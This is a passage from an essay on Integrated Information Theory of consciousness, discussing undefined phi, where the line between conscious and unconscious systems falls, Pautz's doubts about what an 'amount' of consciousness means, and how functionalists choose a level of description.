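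An undefined phi is a worse problem than one that takes too long to calculate. If phi is undefined for a brain, it is neither true nor false that a grid of XOR gates has more phi than the brain. The proof that one-way networks have zero phi still holds, because it concerns models with a finite transition table, but applying it to a real chip requires choosing a description under which the chip is a one-way network.

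Barrett and colleagues think the solution may be to calculate phi from a system's configuration at one instant, perhaps that of its electromagnetic field, without reference to past or future states. That would be a very different theory, and it might no longer distinguish two networks that are in the same state but wired differently. Most of the disputed classifications depend on such differences in wiring.

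### Where the boundary falls

IIT draws the line between conscious and unconscious systems at a phi of zero, which separates networks where every cut makes a difference from those where some cut makes none. Because this is a difference in kind, IIT doesn't have to explain why the line falls at that number. A theory on which systems became conscious at a phi of 5 would have to explain why the number wasn't 4 or 6.

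The line can still depend on very small physical differences. Tanabe proves that under the 2026 revision, a ring of n ≥ 3 noisy copiers, all ON and with reliability η, has a phi equal to the smaller of 2ηⁿ log₂(2η) and −n log₂ η. A ring of a thousand units therefore scores about 0.99 ibits at a reliability of 0.9993, 0.014 at 0.99999, and zero at exactly 1. The revision has a reason for the zero, but the first ring then differs from one with no experience in little more than making errors in seven out of ten thousand updates.

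Exclusion creates further boundaries wherever two overlapping candidates have equal scores. Mayner and colleagues vary K, a setting that makes the units of a six-unit network more predictable as it rises. Above about 0.775, all six units form one complex, and below it they split into complexes of two. Nobody chose this threshold, which falls where the scores of the competing candidates are equal. Water freezes at 0 °C for a similar reason, because ice is the more stable form below that temperature and liquid water is above it. But water's density and hardness also change abruptly when it freezes, whereas the probabilities in the network's table change only slightly as K passes 0.775. So the boundary does have a reason, but the theory is the only basis for thinking that anything important happens there.

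A system that scores zero can still contain experience. Tanabe's network with the self-copying unit scores zero as a whole, but the pair of copiers inside it has more phi than the ring of three. Barrett and colleagues go further. On their reading, exclusion implies that conscious patches fill all of space and time without gaps, and that nearly all of them are "ontological dust" with minimal content. Under the 2026 revision, however, a perfectly deterministic patch would leave a gap. If their reading is right, IIT's line would mostly determine which pieces of matter belong together, and would hardly ever divide conscious matter from unconscious matter.

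Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the dust "proto-conscious" and keeping the word "conscious" for structures above "a certain level of complexity". This might ease worries about the rights of simple circuits, but someone would have to choose the level, a choice that drawing the line at zero avoided.

### What phi is an amount of

The philosopher Adam Pautz raised the doubts about an "amount" of consciousness that Scientific American printed. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015), he accepts that a theory can have strange consequences if it fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals. But he doesn't know what it would mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a person, so he can't judge whether the claim is true.

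In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, Pautz (2019) considers five possible meanings of "amount of consciousness". The amount can't be the intensity of an experience or the complexity of its content, because Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious. It can't be how precisely an experience specifies something, such as a shade of red, because precision has a maximum and phi has none. It also can't be how much of an experience someone can take in and use, because that has a maximum too, and a grid has no cognitive system to take anything in. Some of Tononi's remarks from 2008 suggest that the amount is the number of different experiences a system could have, but someone looking at a white screen could lose their sense of smell without noticing, and would then have fewer possible experiences while their current one stayed the same.

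The 2023 version suggests an answer, since it adds up distinctions and relations, and even an empty visual field has many of both. Pautz may therefore have dismissed complexity too quickly, if complexity includes spatial structure as well as objects and colours. This gives "amount" a meaning, but it doesn't explain why the values of the distinctions and relations should be added up. Counting only the distinctions, for instance, would generally give a different ratio between two coin counters, and we can't tell by introspection which ratio is correct.

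The objection counts most against comparisons of quantity, such as the claim that an expander is vastly more conscious than a person. It doesn't affect whether a system is conscious at all, which Pautz treats as a separate question. Since 2023, it hasn't affected the borders of complexes either, because system phi determines those. But it makes the choice of formula harder to defend, because nobody can check whether a formula measures the quantity correctly without an independent idea of what that quantity is.

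### The functionalist's choice of level

Even without phi, functionalists need to say when two systems perform the same function. Suppose one program sorts a list of names alphabetically by repeatedly picking the earliest remaining name, and another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. They perform the same function if only the input and output count, but not if the steps count too. Even two computers running the first program can have different circuits.

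A functionalist can settle most of the cases in this literature by deciding which relations matter to having a mind. If only inputs and outputs matter, a lookup table has the same mind, if any, as the system it copies. A functionalist who counts every dependence of one gate on another can distinguish the two tollbooths just as IIT does, because phi depends only on the labelled transition table and the current state.

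Hanson and Walker choose a level between these two, where the order of the states counts but not how the units encode them. They choose it because the environment in their examples can't favour one encoding over another. But an environment that responds only to outputs can't favour one series of internal states over another either, so the same reasoning would lead them to ignore internal states altogether. They acknowledge that one can also define behaviour by the specific logic that produces it, and leave the decision to other researchers.

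A functionalist could count as relevant only the states that psychology uses to explain what people do, such as beliefs, perceptions and pains, and treat everything at a lower level as a detail of how the system is built. This is less arbitrary than choosing a level of description case by case, and it gives the answer most people expect for coin counters, which have no such states. It works less well for an animal or a machine whose states only roughly resemble ours, because someone must then decide how close the resemblance has to be.

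IIT's rule for choosing the level is to use the one where phi is highest. Barrett and Mediano consider this rule debatable, and nobody can carry out the search for a real system. Functionalists have no comparable rule, but many of them can do without an exact one. Pautz observes that "cognitive accessibility", a common functionalist condition for consciousness, is so vague that there was no first moment in evolution when an animal met it. If being conscious is just having such access, this is no more troubling than the vagueness of baldness. Pautz finds it much harder to make sense of if consciousness is a further property that arises from access, because a new property would then have appeared at no definite time. Anyone who holds that view needs a sharp boundary as much as IIT does, but has no calculation to supply one.
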